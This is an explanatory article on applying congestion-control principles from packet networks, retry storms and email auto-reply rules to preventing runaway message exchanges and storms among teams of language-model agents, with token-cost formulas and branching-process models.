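# Congestion control principles for preventing message storms in agent collectives

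## Language-model agents, their messages and the resources they share

Congestion control keeps senders from putting more traffic into a shared computer network than it can carry. Engineers developed its main methods in the late 1980s, after parts of the early internet had slowed almost to a halt under their own traffic. Groups of AI agents now have a related problem, because they message one another while they work and can keep doing so after the messages are no longer useful. The networking methods are attractive because they need no central controller, since each sender watches for signs of overload and adjusts its own rate. Whether they work for agents depends on what triggers an agent to act and what resources its messages consume.

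### Agents and their triggers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the maximum number it can take in at once is its context window. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, able to send and receive messages. A surrounding program, usually called a harness, sends the model the task and the history so far. The model responds with text or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or message another agent. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Each round is called a turn.

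Between turns, an agent is idle until a trigger arrives. A trigger is any event that makes the harness call the model, such as a person's instruction, a peer's message, a changed file or a timer. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how triggers are handled in a Microsoft Research system that put up to 1,024 agents on one programming task. A listener writes each new event to the agent's queue and wakes a dispatcher, which combines the waiting events into a single prompt for the agent to work through. Most events that arrive during a turn wait for the next one, but a direct message can reach an agent mid-turn.

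Two of the triggers in Agensh do not come from peers. An agent that has been idle for ten minutes receives a prompt to keep working, and one that ends a turn without posting a finding receives a reminder to share useful ones. These rules are useful because an agent that stops early wastes its share of a six-hour run, but they generate activity whether or not anyone needs it at that moment.

### What a message costs its reader

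Suppose an idle agent has a history of 100,000 tokens, and a peer sends it the message "Thanks, all good." The harness wakes the agent and sends the model the whole history plus the new message. The model then processes about 100,000 tokens to decide that a message of a few tokens needs no reply.

This happens because a model keeps no working memory of its own from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the history each time, and providers charge for tokens read as well as tokens written. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting what an agent's run will cost, starts from the fact that each future request can bill the retained context again. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) gives the growth as a formula. If the first call has an input of I₀ tokens, and the harness keeps the Gⱼ tokens that each step j generates, then the input at step k is roughly

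Iₖ = I₀ + G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ₋₁.

If each step adds the same number of tokens, G, to a starting input of I₀ tokens, the total input over K calls is K·I₀ + G·K(K−1)/2. With a starting input of 5,000 tokens and 500 new ones per step, the total is 195,000 tokens for 20 calls and 590,000 for 40, so doubling the number of calls roughly triples the total input in this example.

A message that stays in the history is also processed again on every later call. If it is 300 tokens long and the reader makes 50 further calls, it adds 15,000 tokens of input, and 19 such readers bring the total to 285,000 even if nobody replies. These figures are upper bounds, because many providers cache recently processed context and charge less to reuse it, and most harnesses eventually replace old history with a summary. The waste is still considerable in practice. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient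 Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent code review pipelines used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, of which 29 to 38% was context read by agents that did not act on it.

### Three ways of connecting agents

**Direct messages** go from one agent to another. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each team member has a mailbox file, and the harness delivers new entries automatically. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* specifies that an agent must send one message per recipient to reach everyone. This slightly discourages broadcasting, because the sender's effort grows with the number of recipients.

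In a **shared channel**, every member agent sees every message, so posting takes the same effort whether four agents read the post or a thousand. Agensh has a team channel and a board of short findings, and the harness forwards each new board entry to every other agent. With 1,024 agents, one entry has 1,023 readers, which may be why the designers capped most entries at 100 characters. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a design in which agents work one after another, and each reads the entire group chat so far before starting. Some harnesses let agents limit what they receive. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation of one "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists. Each agent chooses whether a channel's posts arrive in full, as a snippet or not at all, though a post that mentions an agent by name always reaches it.

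**Shared files** are the loosest connection between agents. One agent leaves text in a folder, and others find it when they look. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) defines a protocol for this, in which each message is a file with a sender, an addressee and a status that moves from open to in progress to resolved. The recipient runs a command to check for new messages, and a message uses none of the recipient's resources until it is opened. Agents also improvise this arrangement. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents with a shared folder and no messaging tool exchanged notes through ordinary files, but only when the experimenters had planted a first message there. The result also depended heavily on the model. Of 150 agents running one model, Luna, 149 came across the planted message and none wrote anything.

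The boundary between files and messages depends on the harness. In Agensh, a change to the shared code repository raises an event that wakes other agents, so saving a file there can act much like sending a message.

A team of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs that could exchange messages. Five agents form 10 pairs and 20 agents form 190, so a team four times the size has 19 times as many possible conversations. Routing every message through a leader reduces the number of links to n−1, which is 4 for five agents and 19 for 20. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison, with O(n²) channels among peers and O(n) through a coordinator. On a shared channel, the load depends on the number of readings, since every agent reads every other agent's posts. If each agent posts once, five agents perform 20 readings and 20 agents perform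 380.

The pair count is a maximum, and teams may stay well below it. In the organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained, the number of pairs that exchanged direct messages grew roughly in proportion to the number of specialists. But those teams were small and had trained under a time limit, so idle talk took time away from their work.

### How a packet network handles traffic

A computer network carries data in packets, small blocks that each contain the address of their destination. The sender is the computer that puts them into the network. A router is a machine that sits where network links meet, reads each packet's address and forwards the packet along the right link. When packets arrive faster than that link can carry them, the router holds the surplus in a queue in its memory. If the queue is full, the router discards packets.

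Senders usually receive no notice when data is lost. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the standard for the protocol behind much of the internet's traffic, describes how a sender can infer the loss itself. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver returns an acknowledgement with the number of the next byte it expects, so "5,001" confirms everything up to byte 5,000. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender treats the data as lost and sends it again, which is called retransmission.

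The sender therefore has to judge how long to wait before resending a packet. The natural measure is the round-trip time, the interval between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. Under the rules in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, 2011), a sender sets its timer from a smoothed average of recent round-trip times and an estimate of how much they vary. Before it has any measurements, it waits one second. If the wait is too short, the sender duplicates packets that were merely late, and the duplicates lengthen the queue that delayed the originals. This is one cause of congestion collapse, a state in which a fully busy network does little useful work.

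Mieczkowski and colleagues compare agents to networked computers and messages to packets, while granting that natural language is more ambiguous than a formal protocol. Some parts match easily, such as an agent's inbox and a network queue. A round trip is the time between asking a peer something and reading the answer, although it is far longer than in a network. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Zarov and colleagues assume in their timing estimates, a peer writing 3,000 tokens may not see a new message for a minute.

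Acknowledgements match less well. In TCP they are automatic, use very few resources and are not themselves acknowledged. An agent that writes "received, thank you" uses a model call, and its message is a new trigger for whoever reads it. A harness can confirm delivery mechanically instead. Claude Code, for example, reports a message as sent once it has written the text to the recipient's mailbox. This does not confirm that the recipient has read or understood the message, which the sender may well want to know.

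### What agents can exhaust

Congestion control on a router protects one line and one queue, whereas agents draw on at least five resources, each with a different owner and limit.

| Resource | Owner | Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-serving capacity | Whoever runs the servers | Tokens the hardware can process per second | Requests queue and every agent slows down |
| Request limits | The model provider, which sets them per customer | Requests or tokens per minute | The provider refuses calls for a while |
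| Context window | The individual agent | A fixed number of tokens | The harness cuts or summarises older history |
| Budget | Whoever pays | Money, tokens or hours | Work stops, finished or not |
| Human attention | The people supervising | What they can read and decide in a day | Questions and approvals wait |

Of the resources that agents share, serving capacity is the most like a network link. In Zarov and colleagues' system, requests from all agents in all running organisations join one queue at the model engine, with no rule for sharing it fairly. An organisation that sends many requests can therefore delay another, even if the two never exchange messages. Agents can overload other shared services in the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which agents made 2.4 million requests to a job queue that accepted 117 jobs.

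Each agent has its own context window, but messages from other agents take up space in it. The agents in Agensh could take in 272,000 tokens each, which is not much when a thousand peers are posting. People can keep up with far fewer messages. In a Claude Code team, every teammate's request for permission appears in the lead agent's session for the user to approve, and Anthropic advises approving common operations in advance to reduce interruptions.

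Easing one limit can tighten another. Summarising a long history frees context space but requires another model call, and adding agents provides more context windows but puts more callers on the same account. An agent also has trouble seeing most of these limits. It can count its own tokens, but it may not be able to see the provider's queue or tell how tired its supervisor is.

### The question, and four conditions to keep apart

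An obvious way to limit excess messages is to appoint a controller, and the evidence favours this for small teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave programming tasks to teams of up to five agents. Teams with tasks assigned in advance finished a median 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while teams that divided the work themselves were only 0.88 times as fast. But a controller can handle only so much, and Zhan and colleagues built Agensh without one because they think this limit holds large teams back. Agents with different owners may also have no common superior to act as controller. The internet had the same problem, which is why its remedies for congestion work from the endpoints. The question is therefore whether agents following simple local rules can detect and damp runaway communication without a central controller.

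A **runaway exchange** is an exchange between agents that continues, at any speed, after it has stopped serving a purpose. For example, after a writer agent and a checker agent finish a report, a timer might still wake the checker every hour to ask whether anything is outstanding, and the writer answers no. Two messages an hour won't overload anything, but over a weekend the two agents together read their full history about a hundred times for no benefit.

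A **message storm** is traffic that grows because each message provokes, on average, one or more further messages. This average is the mean replies per message, m. When m is 2, one message leads to two, then four, then eight. When m is 1, the total grows at a steady pace, and when m is below 1, the chain dies out unless something restarts it. The writer and checker have an m of one half, because each question draws one answer and each answer draws none. The timer keeps them going, so theirs is a runaway exchange but not a storm. A storm can also occur without a runaway exchange, as when news of a serious bug sets off replies that multiply for several rounds while most of the messages are still useful.

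In a **deadlock**, nobody acts because each agent is waiting for another. For example, the writer wants comments before finishing the draft, while the checker wants a finished draft before commenting. *DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents for deadlock with a classic puzzle in which diners around a table each need two forks and share each fork with a neighbour. If they all pick up one fork at the same moment, they all wait for ever. Four of the six agents tested never deadlocked when they moved one at a time, but simultaneous moves did lead to deadlock.

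In a **livelock**, all the agents keep acting but the task does not advance. For example, a checker deletes a paragraph, the writer restores it, and the checker deletes it again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses the term for robots that keep reacting to one another without reaching a stable or productive state. A livelock can happen without any messages, because the agents' actions only need to cancel out, and it leaves the task unfinished. A runaway exchange may involve two agents while eighteen others make good progress, or it may begin after the task is complete. A runaway exchange that involves the whole team and stalls the work is also a livelock.

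The distinction matters because the usual fix for deadlock is an extra trigger. Agents in the organisations of Zarov and colleagues can wait for messages indefinitely, so if they all waited at once, none would ever wake. The harness therefore wakes the CEO when the last active specialist starts waiting, and reports how many turns each peer has taken since the CEO last looked. Agensh uses a blunter safeguard against silence, a ten-minute prompt to idle agents stating that there is always new work. This gives an agent that has finished a reason to start writing to its peers again.

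## Congestion collapse: why more traffic can mean less work done

A team of agents with spare capacity can absorb many pointless messages. As the team gets busier, extra messages displace work, and past some point the team finishes less than it would with fewer messages or fewer members. The engineers who dealt with this problem in 1980s computer networks left unusually precise accounts of it.

### Offered load, throughput and goodput

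Offered load is the traffic senders try to put through a shared resource. The textbook chapter *Principles of Congestion Control* includes retransmitted data in it, so offered load can rise even when users have nothing new to send. Throughput is the traffic the resource carries, and goodput is the part of that traffic that does useful work. If a link carries 100 packets a second and 60 of them are copies of packets the receiver already has, its throughput is 100 packets a second and its goodput is 40.

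Suppose senders gradually increase the load on a link that can carry 100 packets a second. At first goodput rises in step with the load. Near 100 packets a second it flattens and delay climbs steeply, because packets now wait in a queue. Engineers call this bend the knee of the curve. If senders then offer 150 packets a second, goodput can fall, sometimes almost to zero, instead of staying near 100. This is congestion collapse, and engineers call the drop the cliff. The link is as busy as before, so the cause must be what it is carrying.

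### The collapses of the 1980s

The first published description came from an engineer at Ford Aerospace, which ran a private network linking sites in Michigan, California and England. Its slowest links carried 1,200 bits per second and its fastest 10 million, and the long-distance ones were heavily loaded at peak times. Most of the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, had enough spare capacity to hide the problem. In January 1984 Nagle, in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984), also known as RFC 896, warned that this protection was running out, and explained how a collapse develops:

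1. A sudden load, such as a large file transfer, lengthens the queues, so packets and their acknowledgements take longer to make the round trip.
2. The delay grows faster than senders can update their estimates of it. Their timers run out, and they resend packets that are still waiting in a queue.
3. The copies join the same queues and lengthen the delay further, so more timers run out.
4. The routers' memory fills up and they start discarding packets. Senders now have to resend those as well, and each packet crosses the network several times before one copy arrives.

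Nothing is wrong up to the second step. Long queues are normal under load and do no lasting harm as long as only one copy of each packet is in transit.

Nagle added that the final state "is stable", and that the Ford engineers had pushed their own network into it to check. Adding memory to the routers would not help, because packets could wait longer before a router discarded them. The collapse would start later, but a larger share of the traffic would be duplicates. Nagle had also seen a few badly behaved computers congest a router and shut out everyone else's traffic, so a collapse does not require every sender to misbehave.

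The warning came true in October 1986, when the speed of data between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Jacobson traced much of the trouble to the senders' timers. The TCP specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet. But the round-trip time and its variation both grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. This factor is 2 at half load, 4 at three-quarters and 10 at 90%. Jacobson calculated that round-trip times should be expected to vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% load, and that the suggested timer could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that level, senders resent packets that were late but not lost.

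Jacobson also recorded a single transfer between two workstations over a link with 20 kilobytes per second available. The sender began with a burst, and the connection settled into constant resending. It sent one stretch of the file five times, and new data used only 35% of the available bandwidth, or 7 kilobytes per second, however long the transfer ran. The sender's behaviour caused this, not the link. When the same machines used the same path with a gentler start, they wasted no bandwidth on retransmissions and reached the full 20 kilobytes per second after about two seconds.

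### Why the bad state outlasts its cause

One might expect a collapse to end when the extra load goes away. Jacobson's simple model of a queue explains why it may not. Let Lᵢ be the load during interval i, N the new traffic that arrives in each interval, and γ the effect of traffic left over from the previous interval, including the retransmissions it causes. Then

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁.

When γ is well below 1, the load settles (at 20, for example, if N = 10 and γ = 0.5). When γ is above 1, the leftover traffic from each interval produces a larger amount in the next, and the load grows exponentially. Reducing N to its normal level does not stop this, because the growth comes from the γ term, so senders also have to resend less.

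Large data centres have the same problem with requests instead of packets. A client program that gets no answer before a set timeout usually tries again. If the server is merely slow, the retries make it slower, which causes more retries, a loop called a retry storm. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) groups retry storms with other failures that persist after their trigger has gone, and calls them metastable. Brooker (2021) praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) defines a metastable failure as a self-sustaining congestive collapse.

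In their simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. When the queue had room for 150 requests, the server did not recover in the half-hour that followed, but it did when the queue had room for only 35. The likely reason is that a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has already given up and sent another. A queue of 35 clears in three and a half seconds, so the answers arrive in time. Nagle's point about memory therefore applies to this kind of system too.

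In principle, such a state can last forever. Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, describe a server that handles three requests per round and can queue ten. When more than four are waiting, clients resend up to three per round. If ten requests are waiting, the server removes three and the clients put three back, so the queue stays full even if no new requests arrive. They also prove that, in models of this kind, a metastable state requires a feedback loop. A loop alone is not enough, because an ordinary queue also has one, in that its backlog carries over from one round to the next, and it still empties.

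Real systems can operate very close to the boundary. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, ran a database under a steady 6,200 requests a second, with clients that waited three seconds and retried up to four times. They cut the main server's processor capacity by 80% for ten seconds. After the capacity came back, clients were attempting about 20,000 requests a second and succeeding with about 600, and the database did not recover. It did recover from a 78% cut, from an 80% cut that lasted nine seconds, and from the full ten-second cut when its normal load was 30% lower.

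Huang and colleagues derive a safe load from this behaviour. A system will always recover if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which a disruption can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. If clients retry at most twice, one request can become three, so a server that can handle 300 requests a second is safe below 100. With unlimited retries, no load is safe by this rule. Operators seldom leave that much capacity idle, and most of the time running above the safe load does not cause a collapse.

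The same researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and outages most often lasted four to ten hours. The reports were often vague, and companies publish them mainly for severe outages, so the study shows that these failures are real and serious but not how often they occur.

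In October 2025, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, cut off a database that many of its other services depended on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers had fixed that fault by 2:25 in the morning. A separate subsystem then tried to renew its lapsed claims on so many physical servers that attempts expired before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The subsystem made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and began restarting machines at 4:14, which cleared the queues. It finished renewing the claims at 5:28, three hours after the original repair.

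Changing when clients retry or which requests the server handles first may work better than cutting the load, which is the standard response. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30, with clients that retry every four steps. A long enough surge left the server with an ever-growing backlog. The failure disappeared when clients waited longer after each failed attempt. It also disappeared, without the longer waits, when the server handled original requests before retries. Users' demand stayed the same in both cases.

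### An illustration with agents

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose each of n agents can process 12,000 tokens a minute, and each must read two messages of 300 tokens a minute from every other agent. Reading therefore takes 600 tokens a minute per colleague, or 600(n − 1) in all. Each agent has 12,000 − 600(n − 1) = 12,600 − 600n tokens left for its own task, and the team's useful work is

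n(12,600 − 600n).

| Agents | Total processing (tokens a minute) | Spent on reading | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 54,000 | 66,000 |
| 11 | 132,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| 15 | 180,000 | 126,000 | 54,000 |
| 20 | 240,000 | 228,000 | 12,000 |
| 21 | 252,000 | 252,000 | 0 |

The eleventh agent adds 6,000 tokens of useful work a minute, but each of the other ten now spends 600 more tokens a minute on reading, so the team gains nothing. Each agent after that reduces the total. A team of 20 gets as much done as one agent working alone, while using 20 times the processing. With 21 agents, reading each other's messages takes up all of their capacity and no useful work gets done.

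The exact peak depends on the example's assumption that writing uses no capacity. If a written token uses as much capacity as a read one, and each agent posts its two messages once to a shared channel, useful work peaks at 60,000 with ten agents and falls to zero at 20. If agents have to write a separate message to each colleague, useful work peaks at 36,000 with five or six agents and falls to zero at 11.

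The example also assumes that agents read every message. If they read a quarter of the messages, the peak moves to 40 or 41 agents and 246,000 tokens. If each agent follows only four colleagues however large the team, there is no peak, and every extra agent adds 9,600 tokens of useful work. The collapse therefore depends on each agent having more to read as the team grows.

The estimate is also optimistic because it leaves out the history that the model processes with each new message. If an agent processes every message separately and the history is 5,000 tokens long, reading two messages a minute from one colleague takes 10,600 tokens. Two agents together would then do only 2,800 tokens of useful work a minute, far less than one alone. Caching the history and reading messages in batches would recover much of this loss.

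Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that messages save their readers no work. If a 300-token message saves its reader 300 tokens of work, reading it adds no work overall, and if it saves more, the team benefits from having more members to send such messages. The curve bends downwards only when the average message saves less work than it takes to read. That can easily happen in a large team, where most news concerns only a few members' work, but the number of messages alone doesn't show whether it has.

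This example has no feedback loop, so removing ten of the 21 agents would restore the team's output at once. If agents repeated unanswered questions, the overload could sustain itself, as in a retry storm. For example, a reviewer agent might answer one question a minute in order of arrival. Its colleagues together send a new question every two minutes and resend each one every ten minutes until it is answered. A backlog of eight questions clears, because answers arrive before anyone asks twice. With a backlog of 40, an answer takes 40 minutes, and by then its sender has sent four copies of the question. The reviewer now receives two questions a minute and can answer only one, although its colleagues need no more help than before. A real reviewer, unlike a router, might notice the duplicates and answer them together, but it would still have to read them.

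Work can also be wasted without any duplicates. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* describes a form of collapse in which congested links carry packets that another router discards further along. Something similar would happen if an agent used 3,000 tokens to write a report and the recipient's harness cut it from an overfull history before the model read it.

### Slowness, storms and collapse

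A system can be slow without collapsing. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, point out that a plain queue without retries is never metastable. Its backlog grows when requests arrive faster than the server can handle them and eventually clears when they arrive more slowly. Recovery can still take a long time. Suppose a server that can handle 10 requests a second normally receives 9.5, then receives 20 a second for 200 seconds. If the queue has unlimited room and clients keep waiting, the server builds up a backlog of 2,000 requests and clears it at half a request a second, which takes over an hour. The server is slow but has not collapsed, because it works at full capacity throughout and every answer goes to a client that is still waiting for it.

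When Alvaro and colleagues simulated the same surge with a nine-second timeout and three retries, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had returned to 9.5. Limiting arrivals to 8 a second let it recover quickly. The length of the delay is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has collapsed. Comparing goodput with what the system normally achieves at full capacity is a better test. This is harder for agents than for a server because someone has to judge which tokens were useful.

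Waste alone does not prove a congestion collapse. In the run Anthropic described, agents made about 20,000 requests for each job the queue accepted. If the queue could never have accepted more than the 117 jobs it did, those requests were wasteful but did not reduce goodput. If the requests kept it from accepting more, they were part of a collapse.

A message storm does not have to cause congestion collapse. Two agents that thank each other endlessly keep m at 1 and waste money, but if the system has plenty of spare capacity, goodput elsewhere may not fall.

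Congestion can also stop all useful work when m is zero, as in the example of the 21 agents, where each one posts twice a minute on a timer and nobody replies. Limiting replies would change nothing there, but posting less often or reading selectively would help.

A retry storm is not a message storm in this sense, because a sender retries when it receives no answer. A rule against replying to replies would not stop agents from asking the same unanswered question every ten minutes.

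Some collapses involve no extra messages. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter that raised the load on a busy service. Unfinished jobs filled its memory, so the software spent more time on garbage collection, the routine work of finding memory it can reuse. That slowed the jobs, and more of them piled up. The share of successful requests was still falling when the load had dropped more than 20% below its pre-peak level, and operators eventually had to restart the service. An agent could get into a similar loop if a full inbox forced its harness to summarise the history more often, leaving less time to process messages. Servers that run many agents can also lose capacity when their caches overflow, as the section on additive increase describes.

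## Message storms: when replies multiply, and limits that stop them

Whether a message storm grows or dies out depends on m, the mean number of replies per message. A simple model relates m to the size of a group and how readily its members reply. Some existing limits on automatic messages lower m, while others only end a chain of replies once it reaches a certain length.

### Replies as a branching process

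Suppose n agents share a channel, and each agent answers another's message with probability p. Every message has n − 1 readers, so on average it provokes

m = p(n − 1)

replies. Each reply provokes m more, so an opening message leads to m replies, then m² replies to those, then m³. The expected total, counting the opening message, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and use the same model for the survival of family names and the early spread of infections.

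With five agents and p = 0.2, m is 0.8 and an opening message leads to 5 messages in all, on average. If p rises to 0.3, m is 1.2, so each round is on average a fifth larger than the last and the expected total is infinite. Even so, about 60% of chains die out by themselves, including the 24% in which nobody answers the first message. The other 40% grow until something outside the model stops them, such as an exhausted budget.

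When m is exactly 1, the outcome depends on whether replies are random. Two agents that always thank each other never stop. If replies are random, as with five agents and p = 0.25, every chain eventually ends, but a few are so long that the expected number of messages is still infinite.

A channel can reach this threshold by gaining members, even if no agent becomes more likely to reply to a given message. At p = 0.2, a sixth member brings m to 1 and a seventh brings it to 1.2. In a team of 21, m reaches 1 when each agent answers one message in twenty. The total climbs steeply just below the threshold, from 10 messages at m = 0.9 to 100 at m = 0.99, so a channel that has always been quiet may still be close to a storm.

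A storm grows faster when agents reply faster. At m = 1.2, the number of messages per round grows tenfold in about 13 rounds. That takes about a minute if agents reply within five seconds, but 13 hours if they check their messages once an hour, which gives a person time to step in.

### How well the model fits

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents may post. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analysed 223,317 comments from Moltbook's first week, in January and February 2026. Posts that drew any comments averaged 5.57 direct replies. Comments made directly on a post averaged 0.153 replies, and replies to those comments averaged 0.008. The first round was large, but no storm followed because m was far below 1 in later rounds.

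With m at 0.154 after the opening post, the branching formula predicts 5.57/(1 − 0.154), or about 6.6 comments per thread. The actual average was 6.43, but this is a weak test because Eziz estimated the 0.154 from the same threads. The agents were not slow to answer, since when a comment did get a reply, it came within 4.6 seconds half the time. The threads stayed short because over 90% of comments got no reply. The data cannot show whether the agents lost interest or the platform stopped showing them the comments.

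The same data also show weaknesses in the model, most obviously that p is not constant. About 11% of comments in social and casual forums received a reply, but fewer than 2% did in technical ones. Replies also became rarer with depth, as expected when a topic runs out. When Eziz fitted a single rate to all comments, the fit predicted too few replies overall and too many very deep threads. The length of an agent's context could lower or raise p. An agent with an overfull history may lose track of a discussion and drop out, or it may forget that it has already replied and reply again.

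The formula p(n − 1) suits a channel where every member reads every message, like the board of findings in Agensh. If n counted all of Moltbook's more than 25,000 agent accounts, an m of 0.153 would mean that each agent had about a six in a million chance of answering a given comment, but most agents presumably never saw the comment.

Replies are also correlated, since agents built on the same model with similar instructions may react to a message in the same way. Suppose that in the team of five, with p = 0.3, the four readers always make the same choice. Then m is still 1.2, but there is a 70% chance that nobody answers the first message and a 30% chance that all four do. About 88% of chains die out, compared with 60% when the readers choose independently, but the remaining storms are larger.

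In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded over 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 language-model agents and found that claims that attracted responses early tended to attract disproportionately more later. Most of the resulting cascades were small and a few were enormous, so an average such as 1/(1 − m) is a poor guide to the worst case. The model behind that average is more reliable for judging whether a change to the system makes storms more or less likely.

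### How older systems stopped storms

In an Ethernet network, devices called bridges join stretches of cable. When a bridge receives a broadcast, meaning a packet for everyone, it copies the packet onto every link except the one it came from. If the links form a loop, the copies come back and the bridges copy them again. Perlman's slides *Routing Without Tears, Bridging Without Danger* explain that the number of packets can then grow exponentially, because Ethernet packets have no hop count to end the process.

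Perlman (1985) solved the problem of forwarding loops in *An Algorithm for Distributed Computation of a Spanning Tree*. The bridges exchange short messages and choose the one with the lowest identifier as the root. They then find the shortest paths from the root to every part of the network and stop forwarding traffic on all other links, which remain as backups. The links still in use form a tree, which connects the whole network without loops. The method needs no central controller and very little memory in each bridge.

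Designers could similarly limit which agents can trigger which others, but arranging the links in a tree would not be enough. A bridge never sends a packet back along the link it arrived on, whereas an agent can reply directly to whoever wrote to it, so two agents joined by a single link can keep triggering each other indefinitely. To prevent this, triggers must run in one direction only, for example from a planner to a writer to a checker, where no chain can be longer than two hops. But the checker was probably added to report mistakes to the writer, and it can no longer wake the writer to do so.

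Internet routing instead limits how far each packet can travel, because routes change constantly and temporary loops are hard to avoid. Each packet carries a hop limit, a counter that every router reduces by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the packet. This works whatever the shape of the network, and routers don't need to detect the loops.

Email is closer to the case of agents, because each reply is a new message. One out-of-office notice can set off another, which sets off the first again. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, a standard also known as RFC 3834, sets out rules for programs that answer email:

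- An automatic reply should carry a mark, the "Auto-Submitted" field, and programs should not automatically answer a message that has it.
- An automatic reply should normally have only one recipient.
- An absence notice should go out only if the original message names the absent person as a recipient. A post to a mailing list then does not draw a notice from every subscriber on holiday.
- The same sender should not get the same absence notice again for several days, with seven as the recommended default.

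If every program obeys the first rule, automatic replies provoke no further automatic replies and m is zero. The second rule helps when some programs ignore the mark. If each reply goes to one recipient that answers it at most once, m cannot exceed 1, so a loop may continue but traffic does not grow.

Agents cannot adopt the first rule unchanged, because everything they write is automatic and they could never talk to one another. Under a narrower version, senders could mark thanks, acknowledgements and status notices as needing no answer, and the harness could store these without waking the reader. Senders would have to mark messages correctly, because a question marked as a notice would wait unread.

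None of these remedies makes a sender slow down when the system is busy. Moore's seven-day rule comes closest, but the interval is the same whether the mail server is idle or overloaded.

### What a hop limit does to the total

For agents, a hop limit means that the opening message carries a counter and each reply carries a value one lower. When the counter reaches zero, the harness delivers the message but allows no further reply. With a limit of H hops, the expected total is

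1 + m + m² + … + mᴴ,

which equals (mᴴ⁺¹ − 1)/(m − 1) when m is not 1. The following table gives the results for five agents and a limit of five hops.

| Chance that an agent replies (p) | m | Expected messages without a limit | Expected messages with a limit of 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | No finite bound | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | No finite bound | 63 |
| 1 | 4 | No finite bound | 1,365 |

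The limit works well when m is slightly above 1. When every agent answers every message, however, it still allows 1,365 messages, or more than 2.6 million for a team of 20, so the storm may use up the budget before the limit ends it. The limit also shortens discussions that would have ended by themselves, from an average of 5 messages to 3.7 in the first row.

Internet telephony had this problem in practice. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls through servers that can forward one request to several destinations. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes two servers with two accounts each, where every account forwards to both accounts on the other server. Each request becomes two at every hop, so the recommended limit of 70 hops allows 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, more than two billion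 trillion.

Engineers tried a version of this at a test event with the limit set to 20 hops. They let it run for several hours and estimated it would have taken just under ten days to finish. Some servers restarted during the test and rejoined the storm. A lower limit would have helped, but Sparks and colleagues rejected it because it would restrict how far legitimate requests could travel.

Instead, they required any server that forwards a request to several destinations to first check whether the request is looping. This check reduces the two-server example to 14 requests. It is not enough when many accounts take part, because a request can visit them in a huge number of orders before it loops. With ten accounts that all forward to one another, the servers would still send 9,864,100 requests.

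Sparks and colleagues therefore added a limit on breadth. Each request carries the number of branches that may be active at once (60 is recommended), and a server divides this number among the copies it sends. When a branch finishes, its share becomes available again. The limit spreads the branches over a longer time, so that operators can notice and intervene, but it does not reduce their total number. Sparks and colleagues also considered not returning the shares of finished branches, which would have capped the total at the starting number, but rejected this because it would have limited the reach of ordinary requests too much.

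That rejected version may suit agents better than it suited telephony. If an opening message comes with a budget of 30 replies, and each reply uses one and passes on a share of the rest, the total cannot exceed 31 messages, whatever m is. But a useful branch can run out of replies while another leaves its share unused.

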